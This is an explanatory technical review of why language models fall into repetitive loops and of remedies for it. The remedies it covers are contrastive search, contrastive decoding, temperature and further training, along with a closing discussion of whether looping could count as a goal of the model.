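Unlikelihood training and hyperfitting reduce loops by changing a network's weights. Two decoders from 2022, contrastive search and contrastive decoding, avoid most loops without changing the weights or picking tokens at random. Despite their similar names, they work differently. Contrastive search uses one network and compares each candidate token with the tokens already in the text, while contrastive decoding compares the probabilities that two networks give to the same token. Guan and Huang's self-contrastive training differs from both because it changes the weights.

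### Choosing a token unlike the earlier ones

For every token in a text, a network's last layer computes a representation, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and on everything before it. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, proposed a decoder that considers only the k most probable tokens, typically three to ten, and picks the one with the highest score:

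score(token) = (1 − α) × p(token) − α × (highest similarity to any earlier token)

With α = 0, contrastive search is the same as greedy decoding. The method is slow because the decoder has to add each candidate to the text and run the network one step further to find the candidate's representation.

Suppose k = 3, α = 0.6, and the text so far is "The crater is deep. The crater is". The table shows the three candidates' scores, first for a network whose representations are well spread out and then for one whose representations all point in nearly the same direction.

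| Candidate | Probability | Similarity, spread out | Score | Similarity, crowded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deep | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.34 | 0.98 | −0.39 |
| old | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.22 | 0.96 | −0.50 |
| wide | 0.10 | 0.45 | −0.23 | 0.95 | −0.53 |

In the first network, contrastive search picks "old" and the copying ends. In the second, the similarities are too close together to affect the choice, so the search picks the most probable token, as greedy decoding would.

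The contrastive search formula uses the probability, not its logarithm, which gives it an advantage over the dividing penalty in an established loop. With α = 0.6, a repeating token's probability can put it ahead by at most 0.4 in the score, whether the network gives it 0.99 or 0.999999. A rival whose similarity is 0.67 lower therefore always beats it.

Contrastive search still allows some repetition. Su and colleagues give an example in which a passage about a video game uses the name "Tetris" several times. They credit the probability term, which allows an important name to be repeated when the network gives it a high probability. It probably also helps that representations depend on context, so a name's representation in a new sentence is less similar to its earlier one than it would be in a copied sentence.

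### A diagnosis that didn't hold up

Su and colleagues designed contrastive search around a theory of why models loop. In the smallest GPT-2, the representations of tokens in the same sentence had similarities above 0.95. They argued that this closeness leads a model to produce the same tokens at different steps, and called it an underlying reason for degeneration.

Their companion training method, SimCTG, pushes the representations apart. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for every pair of different positions in a passage:

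penalty = max(0, ρ − 1 + similarity)

With ρ = 0.5, the value that worked best, a pair is penalized only when its similarity exceeds 0.5, so a pair at 0.95 receives a penalty of 0.45. Su and colleagues trained the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 further on Wikitext-103 in three ways and measured what share of the two-token sequences in its continuations were repeats.

| Further training | Greedy | Contrastive search | Nucleus, p = 0.95 |
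|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.2% | 44.2% | 4.5% |
| Unlikelihood | 24.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| SimCTG | 67.4% | 3.9% | 4.1% |

SimCTG and contrastive search together matched human text's score of 3.9%. Raters gave the combination 3.57 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.34 for nucleus sampling from the same network and 3.71 for human writing.

But the results in the greedy column count against the diagnosis. SimCTG spread the representations out as intended, yet with greedy decoding the model repeated itself almost as much as before. Su and colleagues' own plots show the same for beam search, where the representations of the opening were well separated but the continuation still repeated itself.

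Later the same year, Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, checked how common the supposed defect was. They measured 38 models with up to 30 billion parameters, covering 16 languages, and found crowded representations only in the small and medium English versions of GPT-2. Earlier researchers who had described the problem as general had looked only at the small version.

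GPT-2 Large loops even though it doesn't have the defect. Su and Collier measured the diversity of its text by multiplying the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are not repeats. If 10%, 5% and 2% of these sequences are repeats, the score is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 84%. GPT-2 Large scored 5.4% with greedy decoding and 92.5% with contrastive search, which required no additional training. Raters preferred contrastive search to nucleus sampling in 64% of comparisons and preferred nucleus sampling in 20%. They rated contrastive search about as good as human text in English and in 11 of the 15 other languages, although the continuations in the multilingual test were at most 64 tokens long.

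Contrastive search therefore remains a useful remedy, although the evidence contradicts its original explanation. Loops don't require crowded representations, since GPT-2 Large loops without them. Crowding doesn't sustain the loops in the small GPT-2 either, since SimCTG removed the crowding but not the loops. Crowding does explain when contrastive search fails. In *A Frustratingly Simple Decoding Method for Neural Text Generation*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2023) found a diversity of only 1% to 3% when they used it on GPT-2 Medium. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who measured the branching factor.) It also failed on BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, where diversity in Chinese was 7%, compared with 75% for human text. Su and Collier's finding that most models are suitable therefore has at least one large exception.

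### Subtracting a smaller model

Contrastive decoding starts from the observation that small models have the same faults as large ones, only worse. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, proposed using a small model as a guide to what a large one should avoid. (This is a third group led by a Li, separate from those who studied repetitive training data and reinforcement learning.) The score of a token is

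score(token) = log p_large(token) − log p_small(token)

but only for tokens that the large model finds plausible, meaning that their probability is at least a tenth of the top token's. The decoder excludes all others. It then looks for the text with the highest total score, using beam search with five candidates.

Suppose the text is "I love oranges. I love" and both models give "oranges" a probability of 0.6.

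| Token | Large model | Small model | Score, in bits | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oranges | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | yes |
| apples | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2 | yes |
| pears | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | yes |
| Tuesday | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 10 | no |

Contrastive decoding chooses "apples" because the large model gives it four times the probability that the small model does, while both models give the repeated word about the same probability.

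Without the plausibility limit, "Tuesday" would get the highest score. Both models give it a tiny probability, but the ratio between two tiny probabilities can be enormous. In one case Li and colleagues describe, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 in a billion under the large model, yet it scored highest because its probability under the small model was tens of thousands of times lower. When they removed the limit, the text became incoherent, and its MAUVE score, which measures resemblance to human writing, dropped from 0.92 to 0.01.

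The limit also keeps tokens that both models predict with high probability from being rejected. GPT-2 splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. The score of "orn" is therefore almost zero, lower than that of many bad tokens. But no other token's probability reaches a tenth of 0.99, so "orn" is the only candidate left and is chosen.

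In an established loop, as at the end of "unicorn", the large model is so confident of the next token that no alternative passes the plausibility limit, and the small model can't affect the choice. Min-p sampling later used the same rule and has the same weakness. Contrastive decoding must therefore work mainly by stopping loops before the large model becomes so confident. It sometimes fails. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) includes a passage about a platoon in the Korean War that dwindles into the word "company" over and over, and a story that ends in a string of "I. I. I."

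Such collapses seem to be uncommon. Li and colleagues paired GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with the smallest GPT-2, and paired OPT models of 6.7 and 13 billion parameters with one of 125 million. Each pair continued news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction for 256 tokens. On Wikipedia, the larger OPT had a diversity of 0.03 with greedy decoding, 0.92 with nucleus sampling and 0.91 with contrastive decoding. For GPT-2 XL on the same articles, raters found contrastive decoding more coherent than nucleus sampling in 71% of comparisons and less coherent in 20%. Its advantage in fluency was smaller, and for GPT-2 XL's fiction the raters leaned towards nucleus sampling.

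### Avoiding loops without randomness

Plain sampling hardly ever loops and greedy decoding loops constantly, but randomness is not the only way to avoid loops. Contrastive search and contrastive decoding are both deterministic, and both search for the highest score, as greedy decoding and beam search do. They avoid most loops because they maximise a score other than the text's probability under the model.

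Li and colleagues also tried sampling from the contrastive score instead of maximising it. In the example above, the chance of picking each word would be proportional to the ratio of the two models' probabilities, so "oranges", which maximising never picks, would come up one time in seven. Because the score already ranks copies low, sampling mostly makes them more likely to be picked. In most of their tests, it did produce more repetition. For the larger OPT on Wikipedia, diversity fell from 0.91 to 0.80. The exception was GPT-2 XL's fiction, where sampling raised diversity from 0.83 to 0.90.

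They also scored three kinds of Wikipedia-style text with both measures. Converted to bits per token, the averages are:

| Text | Surprisal under the large model | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| Sampled | 4.2 | 0.85 |
| Human | 4.6 | 0.89 |

A decoder that minimises surprisal should favour the repetitive text by a wide margin. With the same probabilities from the large model, a decoder that maximises the contrastive score should favour human text over either of the others.

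Randomness might matter more in longer texts. Like any deterministic decoder, contrastive search has to cycle eventually. Yang and colleagues found that the diversity of text from both contrastive methods fell steeply as the output grew from 256 to 768 tokens, while the diversity of human text hardly changed. Few of the other experiments generated more than 256 tokens.

### Which of the two writes better?

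Su and Xu compared the methods directly, using GPT-2 XL and the same prompts as Li and colleagues. The table gives their results for Wikipedia. The last measure, which they call coherence, is the average surprisal of the text under another model, OPT-2.7B, with the sign reversed, and is given here in bits.

| Decoder | Diversity | MAUVE | Surprisal under OPT-2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.8% | 0.05 | 0.6 |
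| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 92.2% | 0.87 | 4.4 |
| Contrastive decoding | 88.0% | 0.91 | 3.2 |
| Contrastive search | 89.4% | 0.78 | 2.3 |

Contrastive decoding scores higher than contrastive search on MAUVE, but four raters, asked which of two texts a human was more likely to have written, chose contrastive search more often. They chose it in 65% to 68.5% of comparisons, depending on the kind of text, and contrastive decoding in 29.5% to 33%. Su had helped to invent contrastive search, but there is also some independent evidence. Yang and colleagues had raters compare the Yang team's method with each of the others, and contrastive search did best against it and contrastive decoding worst.

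MAUVE may be the weaker guide here. In *Adaptive Contrastive Search*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and colleagues (2024) adjusted k and α according to the network's certainty, and raters slightly preferred the result to the original contrastive search. A more extreme version beat the original on MAUVE for all three kinds of text, but raters found it less coherent in 48% of comparisons and more coherent in only 16%. MAUVE also ranks contrastive search and contrastive decoding inconsistently. In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that contrastive search scored higher on MAUVE with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, by 0.97 to 0.85 for news, but that the two methods scored equally at 70 billion.

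The surprisal column is more relevant to what causes loops. Text from contrastive search was about half as surprising as text from nucleus sampling, yet nearly as varied. With SimCTG too, text from contrastive search was somewhat more predictable than human text under the same network, at 4.2 bits per token against 4.6. Hyperfitting also produces unusually predictable text that doesn't loop, but in contrastive search the predictability comes from the decoder, which always picks from the top few tokens.

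In Shi and colleagues' tests, contrastive search took 1.5 to 2 times as long as greedy decoding, and contrastive decoding took about 1.4 times as long. Contrastive decoding was also sensitive to its settings. On summarisation, Li and colleagues got worse results from subtracting a small model's scores than from ordinary beam search. Their explanation is that the most probable summary is already good in both models, so the subtraction removes something worth keeping.

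### Contrast beyond repetition

Chat models need both methods less. Shi and colleagues found that the chat versions of Llama 2 repeated themselves far less, even with greedy decoding, and that the choice of decoder mattered less. Researchers have since applied contrast mainly to other faults. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes contrastive decoding as a way to remove common words and repetition, but the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) defines it much more broadly, as increasing the difference between a good set of predictions and a bad one. The bad set can come from a model trained on toxic text, or from the same model given a distorted picture.

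Some of these uses still target copying. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), O'Brien and a colleague used contrastive decoding to stop models from merely copying the question while reasoning step by step. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) applies contrast to reasoning only at tokens where the model is uncertain, which saves computation. *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) reuses the similarity penalty from contrastive search to make several versions of a story differ from one another.

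The gains from contrastive decoding vary a lot. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that one method raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average on an audio reasoning test from 69.6% to 82.7% but lowered another model's average on a different test from 75.0% to 73.9%. For models that describe pictures, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) cites Yin and colleagues, who argue that the reported gains on a popular test for hallucinated objects are misleading.

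Subtracting the weaker predictions evidently removes whatever they contain more of, whether toxicity, guesswork or loops, so its success against loops is weak evidence of what kind of fault they are.

### Is looping a small model's habit?

If small models are more prone to looping than large ones, as the success of contrastive decoding suggests, then looping looks like a crude pattern that models partly lose as they grow, rather than something that comes with capability. Li and colleagues' experiments with different pairs of models fit this view. Within a family, subtracting the smallest model's predictions from the largest model's gave the best text. Subtracting a model's predictions from its own gave very repetitive text, and subtracting a larger model's predictions from a smaller model's also gave poor results.

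Larger models repeat themselves less, but the improvement levels off, as it did in the OPT and Pythia models. Under greedy decoding, repeats made up 71% of the four-token sequences from GPT-2 XL and 40% of those from the far larger GPT-3. In Shi and colleagues' tests on news, however, greedy text from Llama 2 had a MAUVE score of 0.40 at 7 billion parameters, 0.62 at 13 billion and 0.42 at 70 billion. Both contrastive methods scored 0.95 on the largest model, so greedy decoding still did much worse at that size.

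The repetitive text had a positive contrastive score, 0.30 bits per token, which means the large model gave it more probability than the small model did. Contrastive decoding ranks loops low because the large model's advantage is smaller on them than on human text. Part of this may be an artefact, since the repetitive text was presumably the large model's own greedy output, and in an established loop both models give the next token a probability near 1, which leaves little room for a difference. Still, there is good support only for the claim that small models loop more, not for the claim that they give loops more probability than large models do.

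Contrastive decoding would also work if both models preferred predictable text, because it would remove a shared preference as readily as a shared habit of copying. Suppose each model's probabilities include the factor exp(−b × S), where S is the expected surprisal of the later text. The score then contains a term proportional to (b_small − b_large) × S. If the two preferences are equally strong, they cancel, just as "oranges" did. If the small model's preference is stronger, the decoder favours surprising text.

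The argument from size makes a sophisticated preference for predictable text unlikely. To steer toward such text, a network has to estimate how predictable the text after each token will be, and small networks should be worst at that. Wu and colleagues found that preparation for later tokens increased with size in the Pythia models, whereas loops become somewhat rarer with size. A cruder preference is still possible. For instance, a small network could have learned that certain stock words lead to predictable text.

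The best evidence about what needs subtracting comes from two much simpler models. Li and colleagues tried a trigram model, which predicts each token from the two before it, in place of the small network. The MAUVE score was only 0.73, so being crude isn't enough. Yang and colleagues also subtracted a model based on short sequences, but theirs learns only from the text so far:

score(token) = p(token) − 3 × (how often the token followed the same words earlier in this text)

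The last term combines counts for sequences of up to three tokens, with most of the weight on the longest. After "I love oranges. I love", it gives "oranges" a score of about 0.99. Multiplied by 3, that score outweighs any probability the network could assign, so the method picks another of the network's top six choices. This is close to a ban on repeating any three-token sequence, and Yang and colleagues accept that names may need to be exempt.

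This method kept diversity between 0.93 and 0.97 on all three English models tested, including GPT-2 Medium, where contrastive search had collapsed and contrastive decoding had fallen to 0.68 on fiction. Raters preferred its text to contrastive decoding's by 1.3 to 1. Its running count of word sequences, like the repetition penalties, doesn't depend on how predictable the later text will be. Subtracting that count still stopped the loops, which suggests that they come from copying the text so far. Yang and colleagues didn't measure surprisal, though, so a weak preference based on predictability could have gone unnoticed here too.

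## Why do reasoning models still loop at low temperature?

Loops had become uncommon in ordinary chat models, but they returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In that chain of thought, the model is meant to restate the problem, check earlier steps and start again after a mistake, so there are many points where a loop can begin. Developers mostly deal with this by telling users not to set the temperature too low.

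### What developers recommend

The instructions for QwQ-32B, which a user quotes in a Hugging Face discussion, recommend a temperature of 0.6 "instead of Greedy decoding to avoid endless repetitions". The instructions for Qwen3-8B, reproduced in NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, give the same temperature and add "DO NOT use greedy decoding".

Newer models have higher recommended temperatures. AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.8 27B* lists 1.0 for thinking mode, with no repetition penalty, and 0.7 for direct answers. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* also lists 1.0, with no nucleus truncation. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning.

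In July 2026, Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k, according to the change log techdevnotes (2026). Google tells developers that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores these settings and that future models will return an error. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the instruction to remove them, and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* also restricts frequency and presence penalties. Google doesn't give looping as the reason. As a side effect, outside researchers can't compare greedy decoding with plain sampling on these models, a comparison that revealed much about GPT-2.

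The recommended settings may not always prevent loops. In Hugging Face's *Qwen 3.8 get stuck in massive 20k–50k token thinking loops on SGLang?*, a user describes the model thinking for 20,000 to 55,000 tokens before writing any code, even after changes to the temperature. This is one person's account, and some of that text may have been slow progress rather than repetition.

### How often reasoning models loop

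In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine openly released reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. For each problem, they generated 20 answers at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer and no repetition penalty.

They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times. The rule is strict because mathematical reasoning legitimately reuses long expressions. When they required only 10 tokens appearing 10 times, the share of QwQ-32B's answers counted as looping rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless.

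| Model | Looping answers at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (OpenThinker3's teacher) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

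Every model looped less as the temperature rose, as GPT-2 had for Holtzman and colleagues. Within each family, smaller models looped more.

The most informative comparison is between OpenThinker3, a distilled model, and QwQ-32B, the larger model that wrote its training text. OpenThinker3 loops 30% of the time and QwQ-32B 4%. If OpenThinker3 had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities exactly, it would loop equally often under the same decoder, so the gap must come from errors in what it learned. The gap doesn't show how large those errors are, because a tiny error can completely change the output of greedy decoding.

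Harder problems also led to more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest. The two Phi-4 models were the exception. They often solved an easy problem and then got stuck repeatedly announcing that they were about to present the answer.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built 700 tasks that are especially likely to cause loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. They distinguished loops of digits from loops of whole statements. Digit loops were about as common in reasoning models as in others. Among openly released models, statement loops appeared in 4% to 45% of the reasoning models' answers, but in less than 3% of the answers from models that had only been pretrained or tuned on instructions. Pipis and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because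 reasoning models learn from text containing many restatements and fresh starts. But statement loops aren't inevitable in reasoning models, since the rate was below 2% in five of the six that Duan and colleagues tested through online services.

Duan and colleagues report no significant relationship between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the table above, but their figures are mixed. In the distilled Qwen family, the total looping rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, while in the Qwen3 family it stayed near 30% from 8 to 32 billion. Size may help only when it makes the task easier to learn.

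### When the next step is hard to learn

In one AIME problem, 12 letters are paired into six two-letter words, and the solver must find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counted the possible pairings, but then kept restating that the two letters of each word are in alphabetical order.

Pipis and colleagues cut this text off where the final loop began and had both the student and the teacher continue it. With greedy decoding, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each one contained an insight needed for the solution. GPT-5 identified such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. At a temperature of 1, the counts were 32 and 8.

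Their explanation starts from a point in the reasoning where the teacher either takes a step forward, with probability 1 − p, or goes back over something, with probability p. Going back is easy to learn because it only requires repeating earlier text. The right step forward depends on the problem, and the student can't tell it apart from n − 1 wrong ones. Pipis and colleagues prove that the student then minimises its average surprisal on the teacher's text with these probabilities:

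q(step back) = p

q(each possible step forward) = (1 − p) / n

If p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student gives the step back the same probability as the teacher does, 0.3, but gives each step forward only 0.7 / 5, or 0.14. Greedy decoding from the student's probabilities therefore always goes back, even though the teacher takes the right step 70% of the time and would always move forward under greedy decoding. With p = 0.3, three indistinguishable steps are enough to make the student go back, since 0.7 / 3 is less than 0.3.

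The next table shows how temperature changes these probabilities, and how likely a student would be to go back ten times in a row if it ignored its earlier attempts.

| Temperature | Step back | Right step forward | Ten steps back in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.0006% |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 35% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 eliminates the loop, but it only restores the student's own probabilities, so the right step still has a probability of 0.14 instead of 0.7.

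### The star-graph experiment

Nobody knows the true probabilities of each step in a real chain of thought, so Pipis and colleagues tested the explanation on an artificial task. The task used a star graph, in which separate paths lead outwards from a central point, the root. It had five paths and a start point connected to the root. The input listed all the connections, the start and the goal, which was the end of one path. The network had to write a walk from start to goal, one point per token.

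The training walks moved one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Almost every step is easy to learn, because most points have only one connection onwards. At the root, however, the network has to choose the one path of five that ends at the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed in 2024 that next-token training fails to teach this choice, even to networks large enough to represent the solution.

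A transformer with 85 million parameters behaved much as the formula predicts. Under greedy decoding, its walks often went back and forth between the start and the root, and only 5.5% reached the goal, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random.

When the researchers shortened the paths, the same kind of network could learn the choice at the root. It solved nearly every example and never looped on these walks under greedy decoding. The training walks still jumped back 30% of the time, so an easy jump back caused loops only when the step forward was hard to learn.

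A step can also be hard for a network because the network is too small. On a slightly harder version of the short-path task, the 12-layer network never returned from the root to the start under greedy decoding. A two-layer network did so about 10 times per walk, and a one-layer network 53 times. This could explain why small reasoning models loop more than larger ones in the same family.

The task also tests for self-reinforcement. In the networks described so far, the probability of jumping back didn't rise as a loop continued. Pipis and colleagues then replaced one training example in 1,000 with a walk that only shuttled between start and root. After this change, the probability usually climbed towards 1 during a loop, and at a temperature of 0.2 the average number of returns per walk rose from 6 to 34. A few repetitive examples were enough to train the network to predict that a text which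 has looped several times will probably keep looping.

### Making the same mistake again

In some loops, the model makes progress and then loses it. On another AIME problem, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made an error that implied the last digit was 0, which the problem doesn't allow. It flagged the contradiction and started again, but repeated the error and reached the same contradiction several more times.

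Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern by making all five paths equally good choices. In the new training walks, the path from the root was random, and a walk that reached the wrong end returned to the root for another random choice. The correct probability for each path was therefore 0.2, which the network learned almost perfectly. But its small errors persisted between visits, so a path that was slightly more likely than the others on one visit tended to remain the most likely. Greedy decoding therefore kept picking that path. Walks took their most-used path 11.8 times on average, and only 44% reached the goal.

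The repetition can't all come from the network copying its own previous choice, because the second-ranked path also stayed the same from one visit to the next 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding never picked it.

The researchers fixed the problem by changing the training walks. Once a walk had tried a path, they lowered that path's probability by 0.1 and gave that probability to untried paths. A network trained on these walks never tried the same path twice under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

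Some loops in real models don't fit neatly into either pattern. Later in the problem about divisibility by 22, the student had found the three sets of digits it needed for one case but kept rechecking them. When the teacher continued from that point with greedy decoding, it also looped in all five attempts, although it had easily escaped the earlier contradiction. The long stretch of confused reasoning before that point may have made even the better model repeat itself, though the teacher may also have learned this step badly.

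### Why temperature is a stopgap

How well raising the temperature reduces looping depends on the size of the network's errors. With five equally good paths, the errors were small. At a temperature of 1, about 99% of walks reached the goal, and their average length was 29.6 tokens, compared with 29.9 for the teacher. In this case, greedy decoding caused most of the looping, and sampling nearly eliminated it.

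The errors were large when the choice at the root was hard. The researchers measured their effect in a version where the teacher sometimes explored wrong paths. At the root, the teacher took the right path with probability 0.5, took a wrong path with probability 0.2, and jumped back with probability 0.3. A student that can't tell the paths apart takes the right one on only 14% of its visits to the root. At a temperature of 1, the trained network's walks averaged 67.4 tokens, versus 24.6 for a perfect learner. Only 72% of the network's walks reached the goal within the token limit, while nearly all of the teacher's did.

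Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap because it eliminated the severe loops but left the network with the wrong probabilities, and its walks were still 2.7 times as long as necessary. Among the remedies for repetition, this is the clearest case of a change to the decoder hiding a fault in the weights.

The OpenThinker3 models show the same pattern. At high temperatures they hardly looped, but their answers remained much longer than their teacher's. This is weaker evidence than the star graph, because a smaller model might need more steps for other reasons, such as having to correct more mistakes.

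Loops sometimes persist even at a high temperature. Duan and colleagues found digit loops at a temperature of 1. They also found that statement loops usually began when a model could neither solve the problem nor stop. The model often restated the same ideas in different words before it began to repeat itself exactly.

### Repairing the weights instead

If the fault is in the weights, more training should reduce it without any change to the decoder. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, used further training to reduce looping in small models that transcribe images of documents in Brazilian Portuguese. These aren't reasoning models, but they also loop. A looping transcription runs until it reaches the token limit, and because the hardware handles many pages at once, it slows down the others too. In some of their tests, one such page nearly doubled the computing time for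 a whole set of requests.

They first trained each model on correct transcriptions. Then, much as the banking engineers had done, they trained it to prefer better outputs to worse ones, using looping transcriptions as the worse examples where possible. The table shows the percentage of 496 test pages on which each model looped until it hit the limit.

| Model | Before training | After correct examples | After preference training |
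|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |

Preference training reduced loops in all five models, but most of these percentages are based on small counts. The largest relative improvement, for Nanonets-OCR2-3B, was from eight looping pages to one. Gemma's drop from 80 to 20 is more convincing. Training on correct examples alone was less reliable. It made Qwen2.5-VL-3B loop more often, although the model's transcriptions became much more accurate.

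Showing a model its own loops as mistakes doesn't necessarily teach it the step it was missing. To repair reasoning models more directly, Pipis and colleagues suggest finding the places in the teacher's text that the student predicts badly and adding short hints there. They haven't tested this on real models.

### Does "risk aversion" imply a motive?

Pipis and colleagues call the first mechanism "risk aversion". In economics, that term means preferring a sure thing to a gamble because of how much one values each outcome, but the student in their proof assigns no values to outcomes. It gives the step back a probability of 0.3, exactly as often as the teacher takes it, and splits the other 0.7 among the steps forward. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable step, so it goes back, because each step forward has a probability below 0.3.

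A real preference for the easy step back would raise its probability above 0.3, and training would penalise that. With the hedged probabilities, the student's average surprisal at this point in the teacher's text is 2.51 bits. It would rise to 2.77 bits if the student gave the step back a probability of 0.6 and each step forward 0.08.

In the main star-graph experiment with exploration, the network's probability of jumping back stayed near 0.3, as hedging predicts. Jumping back returned the walk to the root, where the next step is hardest to predict. A network biased toward predictable text should therefore have favoured the outward paths.

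Smaller networks did give the jump back too much probability. On the short-path task, that probability averaged 0.36 per walk for the two-layer network and 0.53 for the one-layer network. The large network also overestimated the probability early in training. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks learn the jump first because it is common and easy. That explanation seems more likely than a preference for predictable text, which should be hardest for small networks to act on.

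The evidence from real models is less decisive. A preference for predictable text would also produce loops on hard problems, because a difficult step forward is harder to predict than a restatement. Such a preference could most easily arise during reinforcement learning, but the one direct comparison shows little effect. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a small amount of additional reinforcement learning, and the two looped almost equally often.

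A better test would compare how often the student and teacher repeat earlier steps at the same points in the same text, using plain sampling. Hedging predicts equal rates, at least before a loop has begun, while a preference predicts a higher rate for the student. Pipis and colleagues measured only how often each model moved forward. Measuring repetition is difficult because a model can restate a fact in many ways, and someone would have to recognise them all as the same step.

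## Could a fault that a new decoder removes have been a goal of the model?

GPT-2 Large looped in almost three-quarters of its passages under greedy decoding and in almost none under plain sampling. This suggests a simple argument that looping can't have been a goal of the model, because any goal must be in the model's weights, and switching decoders stopped nearly all the looping without changing the weights.

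The best version of the argument also explains where the search for predictable text comes from. Engineers wrote greedy decoding and beam search to look for probable text, and both procedures would do so with any source of probabilities. The search for predictable text may therefore come entirely from the decoder.

But the argument is too weak as it stands. A loop depends on both the network and the decoder, so changing either one can stop it. Hyperfitted models rarely loop even under greedy decoding, and the same reasoning would then imply that the decoder doesn't cause loops.

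### Blocking a goal and removing it

A constraint can block a goal without removing it. A chess program barred from moving its queen still plays to win with its other pieces. Repetition penalties and contrastive search are similar constraints. They penalise copying whatever its cause, so they could work even if the network still favours predictable text and has only lost one way of producing it.

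Plain sampling is different because it does not constrain the output, so any preference in the network's probabilities shows up in the text. A preference that never altered the probabilities would not affect the text under any decoder, and it is hard to see in what sense it would be a preference.

The argument is therefore much stronger with "plain sampling" in place of "a new decoder". It still has a gap, because a network might favour predictable text only once the text is already repetitive, and plain sampling rarely produces repetitive text. A test for this would have to start the network from text that already repeats.

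### When does a system have a goal?

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) described a way of predicting behaviour that he called the intentional stance. You treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires.

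He saw that the standard might apply to too many things. Someone could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we knew that already, so the belief and the desire add nothing.

The claim that the model wants predictable text likewise adds nothing if it predicts only that a loop will continue, because copying predicts that and also which token comes next. If the claim also predicts that the model's text will be predictable in general, the evidence counts against it. GPT-2's plainly sampled text was less predictable than human text, and the entropy of pretrained models' writing rises as it gets longer.

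However, finding a copying mechanism doesn't by itself settle whether the model has a goal. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they didn't notice that the broker could have ordered the same 500 shares in countless other ways. A desire leads to the same result in many different ways, so if a model desired predictable text, we should find it producing stock phrases and memorised passages as well as loops.

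Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make this idea testable by experiment. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Their example of an agent is a mouse on ice with cheese probably to its right. The mouse sets off to the right and usually ends up there. If the ice usually made it slide the opposite way, a mouse that knew this would set off to the left.

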